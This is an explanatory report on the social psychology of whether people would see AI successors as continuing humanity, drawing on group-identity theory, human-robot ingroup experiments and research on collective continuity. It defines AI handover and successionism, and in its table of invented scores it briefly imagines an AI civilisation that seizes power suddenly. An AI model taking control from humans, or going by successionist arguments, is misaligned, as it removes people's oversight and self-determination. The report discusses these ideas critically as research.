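# Would people accept AI successors as a continuation of humanity?

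## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Groups often outlast their original members. The United States Supreme Court first met in 1790, and all of its original justices were dead by 1830, but Americans still speak of it as the same court. When Amy Coney Barrett took Ruth Bader Ginsburg's seat in 2020, people argued about the appointment, but hardly anyone thought the country had a new court. Nations, churches, universities and companies also continue as members die or leave and others replace them.

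The newcomers who replace a group's departing members have so far nearly always been human. But AI systems could replace a group's members one by one until no humans remain. People might consider the result the same group, or a different group with the old name. The same question arises for civilisation if AI systems one day run it, or carry it on after humans have gone. An *AI successor* is an AI system or population that takes over a role, an institution or the future of civilisation from humans.

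### Metaphysics, psychology and ethics

Whether an AI civilisation would be a continuation of humanity is a question in metaphysics, the part of philosophy that asks what things are and when they remain the same thing. Whether people would see it as a continuation is a question in psychology, and whether it would be good is one in ethics. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. People could embrace a successor that had only copied the outward forms of human life, or reject one that had inherited everything they cared about. A real continuation of humanity might also be cruel, and the arguments for and against replacing humanity depend on much besides whether the successor would be a continuation of it.

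Philosophers disagree about whether even a small human group stays the same group when its members change. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) gives the example of an editorial board that replaces a retiring member. If a group simply is its members (the "mereological" view), the new board is strictly a different board. If a group is a structure of linked positions with people in them (the "structuralist" view), the board continues as long as the structure does. Lasagni defends a version of structuralism in which some members still matter, because a structure can reserve a place for a particular person. For example, the band Florence and the Machine has changed musicians since 2007 and fans treat it as the same band, but they would probably stop doing so if the singer, Florence Welch, left.

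In its simplest form, the mereological view rules out an AI successor, but it also implies that today's humanity is not the humanity of 1900, so it is little help in telling one successor from another. A group's structure can also restrict what kind of thing may fill a position, so a structuralist has to decide whether the positions in a human institution are open to anything that can do the job or only to persons. Structuralism is harder to apply to humanity as a whole, because Lasagni's argument covers organised groups such as committees, teams and bands, and humanity has no offices to fill. Humanity looks more like the other type of group that the philosopher Katherine Ritchie distinguishes, whose members share some attribute, and if that attribute is being human, no AI can belong.

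The law has a firmer answer for companies, though the public may not share it. In American law, a corporation that changes its owners and replaces its managers remains liable for its earlier crimes. Diamantis (2022) infers in *Corporate Identity* that only dissolution ends a corporation's legal identity. Diamantis argues from experiments on other institutions that ordinary people are more likely to see a different company when new leadership changes how it behaves. Some corporations already have no human constituents. Diamantis tentatively argues that people would count software as part of a company, because they tend to identify a thing with whatever makes it work and companies now give algorithms jobs that employees used to do. The studies Diamantis reviews did not test this idea directly.

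This report is mainly about the psychological question and what its answer implies for the ethical one. In published studies, no one appears to have asked people directly whether an AI civilisation would continue humanity, so the answer has to be inferred from research on human groups. Much of that research starts from two related theories of how people come to think of themselves as "we".

### How people sort themselves into groups

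Social identity theory grew out of experiments on how little it takes for people to favour their own side. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told participants that they belonged to one of two groups, supposedly because they had overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a page. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) describes a later version that assigned participants to groups by coin toss. Participants then divided money or points between pairs of other people, whom they knew only by a code number and a group label. They had no quarrel with the other group and could not award anything to themselves, but they still tended to give more to their own group (the *ingroup*) than to the other (the *outgroup*).

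Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that participants would accept less money for their own group if that widened its lead over the other group, though fairness also influenced their choices. Critics objected that participants had simply guessed what the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that even these did not always act on it. Even if a hint from the experimenters did trigger the behaviour, that would not explain why competition is so much easier to trigger than cooperation.

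In the theory they built on these results, people divide the social world into categories and place themselves in some of them. A *social identity* is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group. It can be flattering or unflattering, depending on the group's prestige, which people judge by comparing their group with others that seem relevant. Because they want to think well of themselves, they look for comparisons that favour their own group and try to create a difference where there is none. Members of a group that compares badly may leave it, choose a different standard of comparison or try to overturn the ranking.

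According to Jetten (2025), in *Social Identity*, researchers have largely abandoned the claim that favourable comparisons raise individual self-esteem, for lack of evidence. Strong attachment to a group also does not automatically lead to favouritism, since competition increases bias and cooperation reduces it. The finding that a label alone can be enough to make people see themselves as a group has held up better, and it matters more for AI. Under Tajfel and Turner's test, people belong to a large social category if they define themselves as members and others do too. The test does not involve ancestry or bodies, so biology alone would not disqualify an AI successor, but it would not qualify if humans refused to count it as a member.

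### Why "we" grows and shrinks

After Tajfel's death in 1982, John Turner and others developed self-categorisation theory, which is about which "we" a person has in mind at a given moment. Hornsey describes three levels at which people can think of themselves: as individuals, as members of one human group among others, or as human beings. When one level becomes more prominent, the others become less so. A woman may think of herself as an individual among her friends, as a surgeon in a dispute with the hospital's managers, and as a human being while she watches apes at a zoo.

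Which category takes hold depends partly on *accessibility*, meaning how readily it comes to mind, whether from long habit or because something in the situation points to it. It also depends on *fit*. A category has high comparative fit when its members seem to differ less from one another than they do from outsiders, which the theory expresses as a ratio:

meta-contrast ratio = average perceived difference between members and outsiders ÷ average perceived difference among members

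Suppose an observer in a room of French and German engineers sees an average difference of 2 points, on some scale, between compatriots and 3 points between a French engineer and a German one. The ratio for nationality is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. Several AI systems then join the room, and they seem to differ from every engineer by 9 points. The engineers differ from one another by about 2.5 points on average, so the ratio for "human" is 9 ÷ 2.5, or 3.6, and nationality becomes less noticeable. The numbers are only illustrative, but the arrival of AI could in this way make people feel more human and less French, and lead them to see AI as outside their group. A different comparison could put AI inside the group. Staff on a hospital ward who work with an AI system every day might find that "our ward" against "the insurers" fits their situation better than "humans" against "machines".

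People also ask whether a group's members behave as expected. *The social identity perspective* (Hogg, Abrams and colleagues, 2004) calls this normative fit. If an office dispute does not divide people by sex, observers drop sex as an explanation and try politics, religion or profession until something fits.

### Group prototypes and entitativity

Once people start thinking in terms of a category, they see its members through a *group prototype*, their shared picture of a typical or ideal member. A prototype seldom matches the average member. Hogg and colleagues describe prototypes as ideals, often hypothetical ones, that exaggerate the differences between the ingroup and the outgroup. Prototypes also change depending on which groups are being compared. In an experiment that Hornsey cites, Australians' picture of Americans changed when Iraq was added to the comparison.

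Seeing people through a prototype makes them look less like individuals and more like interchangeable examples of the group. The term for this in the theory is depersonalisation. Group members also see themselves this way, and take the prototype's attitudes and conduct as a guide to their own. Depersonalisation also helps explain how a group can seem to survive the loss of all its members. In an example from Hogg and colleagues, two Canadians who meet in a desert belong to the group "Canadians", not to a group of two. Such a group includes people who are absent, and can plausibly include the dead and the unborn. Psychologists have a scale for perceived collective continuity, the belief that a group persists through time.

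The prototype could make people more or less willing to accept an AI successor. An AI system might come closer than most people do to the ideal of a patient doctor or an impartial judge. But a group's ideals shift away from the outgroup's traits. If AI is the outgroup, the theory predicts that people will put more weight on traits AI seems to lack, such as warmth or a body, when they think about what makes someone human.

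*Entitativity* is the degree to which people see a set of individuals as one real unit. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term in 1958, and *Groupness in Preverbal Infants* summarises the cues he proposed for it. Similarity and physical closeness are two of them, but Campbell gave most weight to common fate, meaning that the members' behaviour varies together over time, so an observer who watches two of them can predict what a third will do.

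In *Varieties of groups and the perception of group entitativity*, Lickel, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) had people in the United States and Poland rate 40 groups for entitativity, the degree to which a group seems to be a single unit, and for eight properties such as size, duration and the similarity of members. In both countries the groups fell into four types: intimacy groups such as families, task groups such as orchestras, social categories such as Christians, and loose associations such as people at a bus stop. Among their own groups, participants most valued belonging to the ones they saw as highly entitative. Families and orchestras are highly entitative, and Diamantis treats companies as a textbook case.

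It is less obvious that humanity has it. The psychologist Gordon Allport asked whether humanity could be an ingroup at all. Carmona, Guerra and colleagues (2022) took up his question in *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* by comparing two names for everybody. In their experiment with 224 people from 36 countries, participants thinking of "humans" saw a more unified group than those thinking of "citizens of the world", and were readier to see it as sharing an essence. The name did not affect their willingness to help migrants, so the effect on behaviour may be small.

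The result still points to a difficulty for AI. Earlier research found that "humans" makes people think of the species, its appearance and its biological nature, whereas "citizens of the world" makes them think of attitudes such as openness to other cultures. An AI system could share those attitudes, but it would probably find it hardest to join humanity in the sense of the species, which is the version that feels most like a real unit.

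### Four things an AI successor can take over

An AI system could replace a group's leader while everyone else stays. How well a leader fits the group's prototype matters a great deal. Hogg, van Knippenberg and Rast (2012), in *Intergroup Leadership in Organizations*, stress that effective leaders must seem to embody the group, and that members may otherwise regard a leader as "one of them". They had in mind human leaders with ties to a rival department or organisation. An AI chief executive could look like more of an outsider than any of these leaders.

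AI systems could also replace an institution's staff. A tax office would keep its name, rules and purpose while software did the work of its clerks. This case most resembles the Supreme Court, which keeps its structure while its justices change. Much of the staff can be replaced this way without anyone deciding that it should be.

*Handover* is the transfer of final decision-making power from humans to AI while humans go on living. After a handover, a country could keep the same citizens, language and holidays, and its people might still see it as the same country. But they could object to AI ruling it, so seeing it as the same country would not mean they consented to the handover.

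*Replacement* is a future in which AI continues and humans no longer exist. No humans would be left to judge the outcome, so people can judge it only in advance. *AI successionism* is the view that replacement of humanity by sufficiently valuable AI would be acceptable or good. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses the term more broadly, to include ideologies that present replacement as inevitable. According to the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, successionists believe that AIs could become morally superior to humans, and they would hand the world over to such AIs even if humans went extinct.

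## Whether people count AI as one of us

Whichever of these roles an AI system took over, people would probably find it easier to see the group as the same one if they already considered the system a member. They might do so if it resembled them, shared their goals, carried the group's name, or was on their side against a rival. Researchers have tried all of these with robots and chatbots, and people have usually liked the machine more as a result. In other experiments, however, people separated humans from non-humans more sharply when they thought about AI.

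### Labels and likenesses

Tajfel's experiments showed that very little can make people favour others, and a group label can make them favour a robot too. In *Minimal group*, Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011) presented the humanoid robot NAO to 45 participants as a member of either their own group or another one. Participants who shared a group with NAO evaluated it more favourably, saw it as more human, and were more willing to interact with robots in general.

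A shared nationality can also make people favor a robot. For *Social categorization of social robots* (2012), the psychologists Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt showed 78 German students identical pictures of a robot. Half read that it was called Armin and came from Germany. The rest read that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. The students who saw "Armin" rated the robot as warmer and better designed, credited it with more of a mind, and were more willing to live with it. Jarrett (2012), in *Robot prejudice*, points out that the researchers did not measure prejudice against Turkish people, so students without that prejudice might have answered differently. The result also doesn't show that anyone thought of Armin as a German, since people can prefer products from their own country without seeing them as fellow citizens.

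Resemblance can also make an AI system more likeable. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, measured the personalities of 100 people and had each chat with two versions of the language model GPT-4.1. One version mimicked the participant's personality profile and the other the reverse. Participants knew both were AI, but they felt more affiliation with the version that mirrored them. The affiliation score averages six ratings, two of which were about how similar or different the chatbot seemed, so the result partly reflects people recognising themselves. The other ratings included whether they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood.

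Physical resemblance is a less dependable way to get people to treat an AI as one of them. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) put 215 people through a simulated job interview with a lifelike AI avatar and then rejected all of them. Participants' trust in the interviewer was high regardless of its apparent race and gender, though they suspected more ethnic bias when its race differed from theirs. But they judged the process less fair when the avatar shared only their race or only their gender than when it shared both or neither. If resemblance simply made an AI "one of us", participants should have judged the process least fair when the avatar shared neither.

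### Robots as teammates

A shared team and a shared goal can have a much larger effect. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, put 81 students into teams of two humans and two robots, which competed to guess the prices of everyday goods. Each team's answer was the average of its members' guesses. After each round, a player on the winning side handed out blasts of noise to all eight players. Every player had to get a different volume, from 80 to 135 decibels, so sparing one player meant hurting another. The experimenter told the students that robots heard much as humans do and found the noise about as unpleasant. (In fact a computer simulated the other players' moves, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.)

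The students gave their robot teammates softer blasts of noise than they gave the humans on the other team, whether the robots were small humanoids that talked or wheeled discs that beeped. Team membership accounted for 59% of the variation in volume, and being human or robot for 18%. Both figures are partial eta squared, which excludes variation due to other factors, so they need not add up to 100%.

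The students still felt more part of a group with human teammates than with robot ones. On a seven-point scale, they gave human teammates 5.4, robot teammates 4.5 and human opponents 3.7. They also attributed much more capacity for feeling to their human opponents (5.5) than to their robot teammates (3.7). Fraune describes this second result the other way round in the text, but the reported averages are clear.

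Fraune considers the competition critical to these results, and the game was short. However, Fraune also cites loyalty of this kind outside the laboratory, in military squads that bonded with their bomb-disposal robots and hesitated to send them into danger. An AI system that had worked for years in a hospital or a tax office might earn similar loyalty from its colleagues. But a soldier can protect a robot without thinking that it is a member of the nation, let alone of humanity, and the students in Fraune's study answered questions only about the players in the game.

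### When AI sits across the table

People treat AI less generously when it competes with them for a share. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed the choices of 2,234 people in the United States who played in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although all the players were people.

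In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 per round and players labelled Human earned £0.88. Exclusion explains part of this gap, since players labelled AI were in 83.5% of final agreements and those labelled Human were in 88.2%. But about 71% of the gap came from the smaller shares that players labelled AI received when they were included. They earned less even when all three players agreed to a deal.

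Some participants read that the AI was acting on behalf of a human, who would presumably bear the loss, but the gap was about as large as for an independent AI (£0.148 against £0.160). The gap did not clearly narrow over ten rounds with the same partners. It was nearly twice as large when Human players were in the majority as when AI players were, which suggests that AI colleagues might face a smaller penalty once they were no longer a minority. Godazgar and colleagues could not tell whether players thought AI deserved less or only expected it to accept less.

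People seem to care less about whether a group member is labeled an AI when they can't see what each member did. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a public goods game in which members of a small group decided how much to contribute to a common pot. Participants received feedback only about the group as a whole. Their cooperation depended on how the group behaved, and the AI label on one member did not predict it. An AI clerk whose work is visible only as part of an office's total output might therefore meet less resistance than an AI negotiator.

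Knowing that a conversation partner is an AI can make people feel less close to it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed it was human. What the AI said was evidently good enough to create closeness. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine than actual human conversations* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people can still bond with a partner they know is a machine, but that knowing this weakens the connection. An AI successor could hardly hide that it was an AI, so it would have to win over people who knew what it was.

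### How AI changes the picture of a human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, tested a close variant of the prediction that people will stress whatever AI seems to lack. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do, such as using language, using logic and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that people saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the rest.

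About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable traits of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect" and report, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that it appeared across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants.

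As the researchers expected, participants rated the attributes that AI lacks as more essential to being human. The researchers also expected them to play down the attributes that AI shares, but participants rated logic and language as just as essential as before.

Something similar happens in judgements of art. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after ChatGPT's release, people discussing art on Reddit and critics on the site Artnet gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. In an experiment, people who first evaluated an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to such criteria when they then rated a human-made one.

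Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar to most people, and their list is now dated. Many users would now say that a chatbot has a personality, and some that it has a sense of humour. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to AI's progress or keep finding new ways to tell humans from machines. If people keep finding new ways, an AI successor could acquire one human trait after another and still not count as one of us, because people would come to see the traits it still lacked as the ones that matter.

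### Robots and divisions among humans

Seeing AI as separate from humanity might make people less prejudiced against each other. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) argued that robots make the differences between human groups look small. For example, Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but both are made of flesh and blood, unlike robots. In six studies with 3,312 participants, the researchers tested whether thinking about robots was linked to prejudice against immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations.

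In one study, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of human outgroups as in-laws, bosses, politicians, doctors and military commanders. Participants who also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in these roles rated the human outgroups almost 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who didn't. In another study, participants acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and gave its workers bonuses that averaged about $100. When all the workers were human, Black workers got $4.67 less than White workers. When some were robots, the gap shrank to $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero.

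The last two studies tested whether a stronger sense of common humanity (the researchers call it "panhumanism") explained the change. In the final one, 607 people showed how close they felt to humanity by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Those who had read that robots might soon marry people, take their jobs and run for office chose circles with more overlap, and they also viewed human outgroups more favourably. However, the text asked them to consider how they might feel about other humans in such a world, which encourages that kind of answer.

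Across the studies, the effect on prejudice was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the fifth study, writing about robots increased panhumanism but had no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues also found that among 37 countries, prejudice rose more in those that automated fastest, partly because of unemployment. They suggest that robots unite people when they look like a separate group, such as humanoids in a factory, and divide people when they look like an economic change, such as self-checkout tills.

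Robots thus appear to weaken the boundaries between human groups, while AI appears to strengthen the boundary between humans and machines. These findings are compatible because Santoro and Monin asked what makes someone human, whereas Jackson and colleagues asked how people feel about other human groups. Self-categorisation theory can accommodate both results. Next to a robot, humans look more alike, and whatever they have that the robot lacks stands out. Neither result suggests that people count AI as one of us, and a stronger sense of common humanity might even help to exclude it. Jackson and colleagues did not test that, because their main outcomes were all attitudes towards other humans.

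The same theory can explain why Fraune's students sided with robots. Each team had two humans and two robots, so coloured armbands distinguished teammates from opponents, but being human did not. An AI system may therefore be most likely to count as "one of us" when the other side has AI too. Two rival countries that both relied on AI might each come to think of "our" systems and "theirs". A public argument about whether AI should govern would have the opposite effect, because it sets humans against AI.

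The contrast also depends on AI seeming unlike people. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when autonomous agents show social and emotional skills, people credit them with something like a human mind and then see other people as less human. Machines and humans come to seem more alike, but people still think machines have less of a mind, so the comparison lowers their view of humans. According to *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, a summary from the London School of Economics, participants who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their employees. Robots with extreme, non-human abilities instead made people seem more human. A warm, sociable AI successor might therefore seem closer to humanity partly because it lowers people's opinion of humans.

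### Concern for AI and fear of it

People may care how an AI system is treated without regarding it as a member of their group. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) studied this concern in four experiments with 2,702 American adults, who read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. The researchers varied whether Corion was autonomous (able to govern itself) and whether it was sentient (able to sense and feel). In one version, a cool breeze prompted an autonomous Corion to turn itself on, drop its calculations and read about wind. In another, a sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time.

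Participants then rated Corion's mind and said whether AIs in general deserve respect, whether fairness applies to them, whether they might harm people, and whether governments should ban some advanced forms of AI. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

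| Outcome | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

Both descriptions greatly changed what people thought of Corion but only slightly changed their attitudes to AI in general. The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined the two descriptions in every possible way and so give a better comparison. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises moral concern more than autonomy does. In the third experiment, sentience had a clearly larger effect on the good treatment measure (partial eta squared of 0.04, compared with 0.01 for autonomy), but in the fourth, both effects were 0.02. Either trait alone raised concern, and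 an AI with both did not raise it significantly more than one that was only sentient.

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect was tiny in the last one (0.003). Sentience raised perceived harm only in the second experiment, perhaps because readers assumed that an AI with feelings would also have a will of its own. Autonomy had no effect on support for bans, while the effect of sentience varied from one experiment to the next. An AI successor would need a good deal of autonomy to govern a country or run a company, and that autonomy would make it more alarming to people.

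None of the questions was about whether AI belongs to "us". A person can believe that dogs deserve kindness, or that citizens of a rival country deserve fairness, without counting either as part of their own group. Members usually have further rights, such as a say in the group's decisions and a right to carry on its name. Someone who opposes cruelty to AI might still refuse to let it inherit anything from humanity.

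Psychologists who study conflict between groups distinguish *realistic threats*, which are tangible, from *symbolic threats*, which concern identity and values. Pauketat and colleagues apply the distinction to AI, classing threats to jobs, energy and human survival as realistic and threats to human uniqueness, values and autonomy as symbolic. Their measure of harm does not separate the two, but they cite earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous increased both kinds of perceived threat, as well as support for halting robotics research.

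A handover that guaranteed everyone's income and safety would address much of the realistic threat but leave the symbolic one in place. Reducing one symbolic threat can also increase another. An AI successor that adopted human values would give people less reason to fear for those values, but would leave them with less that is unique to humans.

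## How people come to see a group as lasting through time

The experiments on robots and chatbots tested how people treat an AI system they are dealing with now. A successor also has to carry something on after the people it replaced have left or died. Human groups already continue through human successors. Everyone alive in 1900 has since died, but hardly anyone thinks that humanity ended and a different group took over its name.

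### Why a change of generations counts as continuity

One reason people see a group as lasting through time is that its generations overlap. If people have children at 30 and live to 80, a child shares 50 years with its parents and 20 with its grandparents. In most countries about one person in a hundred dies in a given year, so the group's membership changes gradually.

Overlap also gives older members time to teach. Elban (2022) writes in *The adaptation of perceived collective continuity scale* that in the earliest known societies, older people were the natural teachers of the young, passing on survival skills and the culture of earlier generations. The sociologist Maurice Halbwachs described a "living link" between generations, through which parents and grandparents hand down a past that the young never experienced.

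Children usually learn their culture from the families they descend from, but Canadian governments once tried to prevent this in Indigenous families. Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada’s First Nations*, describe how official policy condemned Indigenous cultures, criminalised their religions, forbade their languages and suspended parents' right to raise and educate their own children. The children were still their parents' descendants, but they could learn much less of their parents' way of life. AI systems would be close to the opposite case, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing but have no human ancestors.

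Children are also weaker than their teachers for many years, so adults can correct them and see how they are turning out before having to depend on them. An AI system may be better at a job than its human colleagues from the day it starts, which would leave people much less time to correct and assess it.

### Two kinds of continuity and a scale to measure them

In *Perceived collective continuity*, Sani, Bowe and colleagues (2007) developed a questionnaire to measure how far people see their own group as lasting through time. In both of their studies, run in two countries, people's answers varied along two dimensions. *Cultural continuity* is the belief that a group's values, norms and traditions pass from one generation to the next. *Historical continuity* is the belief that the periods and events of the group's past are causally linked in one story.

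A group can have strong historical continuity but weak cultural continuity, like a country that lost its old language and religion through a well-documented series of conquests and reforms. The reverse is also possible. A remote village might keep its customs for centuries while its people remember almost nothing that happened there.

The scale has 12 statements, six for each dimension, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. In the Spanish version, one cultural item is "Spanish people have passed on their traditions across different generations", and one historical item is "Major phases in Spanish history are linked to one another". Elban gives the original reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, as 0.82 for the cultural items, 0.77 for the historical ones and 0.80 for the whole scale. Alpha approaches 1 as people's answers to different items become more consistent. When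 Scottish students took the test twice, three weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.74, so the scale measures something fairly stable.

The distinction between the two dimensions, cultural and historical continuity, is less firm. Elban translated the scale into Turkish and gave it to two samples of students, 249 and 295 people. Elban dropped two historical items because they fitted both dimensions about equally well. The item about passing on traditions, which sounds like a measure of cultural continuity, fitted the historical dimension instead. One dimension accounted for 62% of the variation in answers and the other for only 10%. In France, *An Exploration of the Perceived Collective Continuity Scale* found both dimensions when people rated the French, but only one when they rated the people of the Camargue, a region in the south. People may therefore not separate culture from history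 when they think about humanity as a whole.

People who saw their group as more continuous also identified with it more strongly and thought more highly of it. *Perceiving collective continuity* (Sani, 2008) later reported much the same link between perceived continuity and identification among 200 students (standardised coefficient 0.43) and 180 members of the Scottish public (0.42).

Sani and colleagues argue that entitativity explains the link. A Spaniard who sees Spanish life as continuous through time comes to see the Spanish as more of a unit, and therefore feels moreSpanish. Their second study supported this account, as continuity statistically predicted identification largely through entitativity. This order is plausible and fits the earlier finding that people most value the highly entitative groups they belong to. But participants answered all the questions at about the same time,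 so the survey can't rule out that people who already love their country see it as more united and more enduring as a result.

People who see their group as strongly continuous can want different things for it. Sani asked 80 Scottish and 90 Valencian students whether their homeland should be independent. Scots who saw Scotland as more continuous were keener on leaving the United Kingdom, while Valencians who saw Valencia as more continuous were less keen on leaving Spain. The Valencians identified more with Spain than the Scots did with Britain. If people came to think of humans and AI as parts of one civilisation, pride in humanity's long history might likewise lead some to want to keep humans separate and others to feel that AI belonged to the same history.

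### What an average score can hide

Researchers often report one overall score. According to the *List of Variables* for Sani's later project, this is the sum of the 12 answers divided by 12. Since each dimension has six items, the overall score is also the average of the two dimension scores:

overall continuity = (cultural score + historical score) ÷ 2

Suppose a respondent uses an adapted version of the scale to rate three imaginary AI civilisations as continuations of humanity. All the answers are invented.

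| Imaginary AI civilisation | Cultural score | Historical score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans built it and gave it control step by step, but it has dropped human languages, arts and morals | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| It keeps human languages, arts and morals, but it took power suddenly, and nothing earlier in history seems to have led up to it | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| It keeps some human customs, and its origins are partly clear | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

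For the civilisation that dropped human culture, the respondent might answer 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 on the cultural items and 7, 6, 7, 6, 7 and 6 on the historical ones. The 12 answers add up to 48, so their average is 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. The respondent strongly objects to two of the three civilisations, but seems lukewarm about all three from the average alone. The two objections also call for different remedies. Teaching the AI human values would help if it had dropped them, but would do nothing about a sudden seizure of power.

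The wording would also matter, because every item in the original scale names a people, such as the Spanish, and so assumes there is one group to ask about. An item that began "Humans have passed on" would make little sense for a world without humans, and one that began "Our civilisation has passed on" would partly assume that the AI belonged to it. The scale also measures how continuous a group seems, not whether people judge it to be the same group, which other experiments test directly.

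### What a sense of continuity does for people

People who see their group as lasting through time seem to feel less anomie, the sense that society has no dependable rules or purpose. Sani, Bowe and Herrera (2008) found this in a survey of 145 members of the Spanish public, reported in *Perceived collective continuity and social well-being*, and Sani reports the same pattern in a companion survey of 150 people in Dundee. The correlations were modest, at −0.25 in Spain and −0.27 in Scotland, so perceived continuity accounted for about 7% of the variation in anomie. The researchers argue that perceived continuity improves well-being by making people prouder of their group. Their data fit that explanation, but they probably also fit the idea that contented people take a rosier view of their nation's past.

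Experiments offer better evidence about cause and effect. Terror management theory holds that people cope with their mortality partly by attaching themselves to something that will outlast them. In *Perceived collective continuity and ingroup identification as defence against death awareness*, Sani, Herrera and Bowe (2008) asked 88 students in Valencia to write about either their own death or their next important exam. The students then rated their mood on a list of 60 emotions, as a distraction, and completed the continuity scale for Spain. Those who had written about death averaged 5.27 on the scale, compared with 4.93 for those who had written about an exam. They also identified more strongly with Spain (5.65 compared with 5.18), although their general mood was no worse. Sani obtained the same results with another 80 students.

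The researchers conclude that thoughts of death make a group seem more lasting, which then makes people identify with it more. They also tested the reverse order, in which identification rises first. Their preferred order scored 1.96 on the test they used, which is the usual threshold for significance, and the reverse order scored 1.76. The data therefore barely favour one order over the other, and the researchers' claim that the data unequivocally exclude the reverse order is too strong.

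Anyone who imagines humanity being replaced has to imagine all humans dying. The theory suggests this would increase people's wish for something that lasts. They might then look harder for signs of humanity in its AI successors, or cling more tightly to humanity as it is. The students' answers don't show which of these people would do, because the students were thinking about Spain, which would still exist after they died.

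### Continuity and suicide in First Nations communities

The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde have linked being suicidal in adolescence to lacking a sense of personal continuity. They first asked more than 200 young people how they could still be the same person after all the ways they had changed. Older adolescents usually pointed to a deeper personality beneath the surface changes, or explained how their past had caused their present. These answers closely resemble cultural and historical continuity, but concern one person instead of a group. Of about 50 adolescents who were actively suicidal, 84% could give no workable answer, whereas psychiatric patients of the same age who were not suicidal always could. Chandler and Lalonde suggest that people who feel no connection to their future selves have less reason to protect them.

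They then asked whether the same might be true of communities. British Columbia had 196 First Nations bands, or officially recognised Indigenous communities. Between 1987 and 1992, Indigenous people there aged 15 to 24 died by suicide at a rate of 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 for all young people in the province. But 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides. Chandler and Lalonde compared the bands on six signs that a community was preserving or rebuilding its culture.

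| Sign of cultural continuity | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year where present | Where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early pursuit of land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most children in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

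First Nations bands with none of the six markers of cultural continuity had a rate of 137.5 youth suicides per 100,000, and those with all six had no youth suicides in the period. Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations* reports a similarly uneven pattern for 1993 to 2000, when about 90% of youth suicides occurred in 12% of the bands. Neither remoteness nor a rough index of poverty explained much of the difference between bands. But nearly all the bands were poor, so comparing them could easily miss an effect of poverty.

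These figures can't establish that cultural continuity prevents suicide. Many of the communities are so small that a single death can greatly change the rate. The figure for self-governing bands amounts to two deaths in five years among about 2,200 young people. Chandler and Lalonde accept that some third factor might explain both the suicide rates and the communities' efforts. A well-led community, for instance, might be better both at winning land claims and at looking after its young people. The researchers also had no data on what the young people in each band believed about their culture, and had to rely on government records.

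Most of those records measure whether a community controls its own government, schools and clinics, and only the cultural building is obviously connected with customs. If that control is what protects people, a handover to AI could harm them even if it preserved every language and festival, because AI would make the decisions that the community used to make for itself.

### Expecting the future to resemble the present

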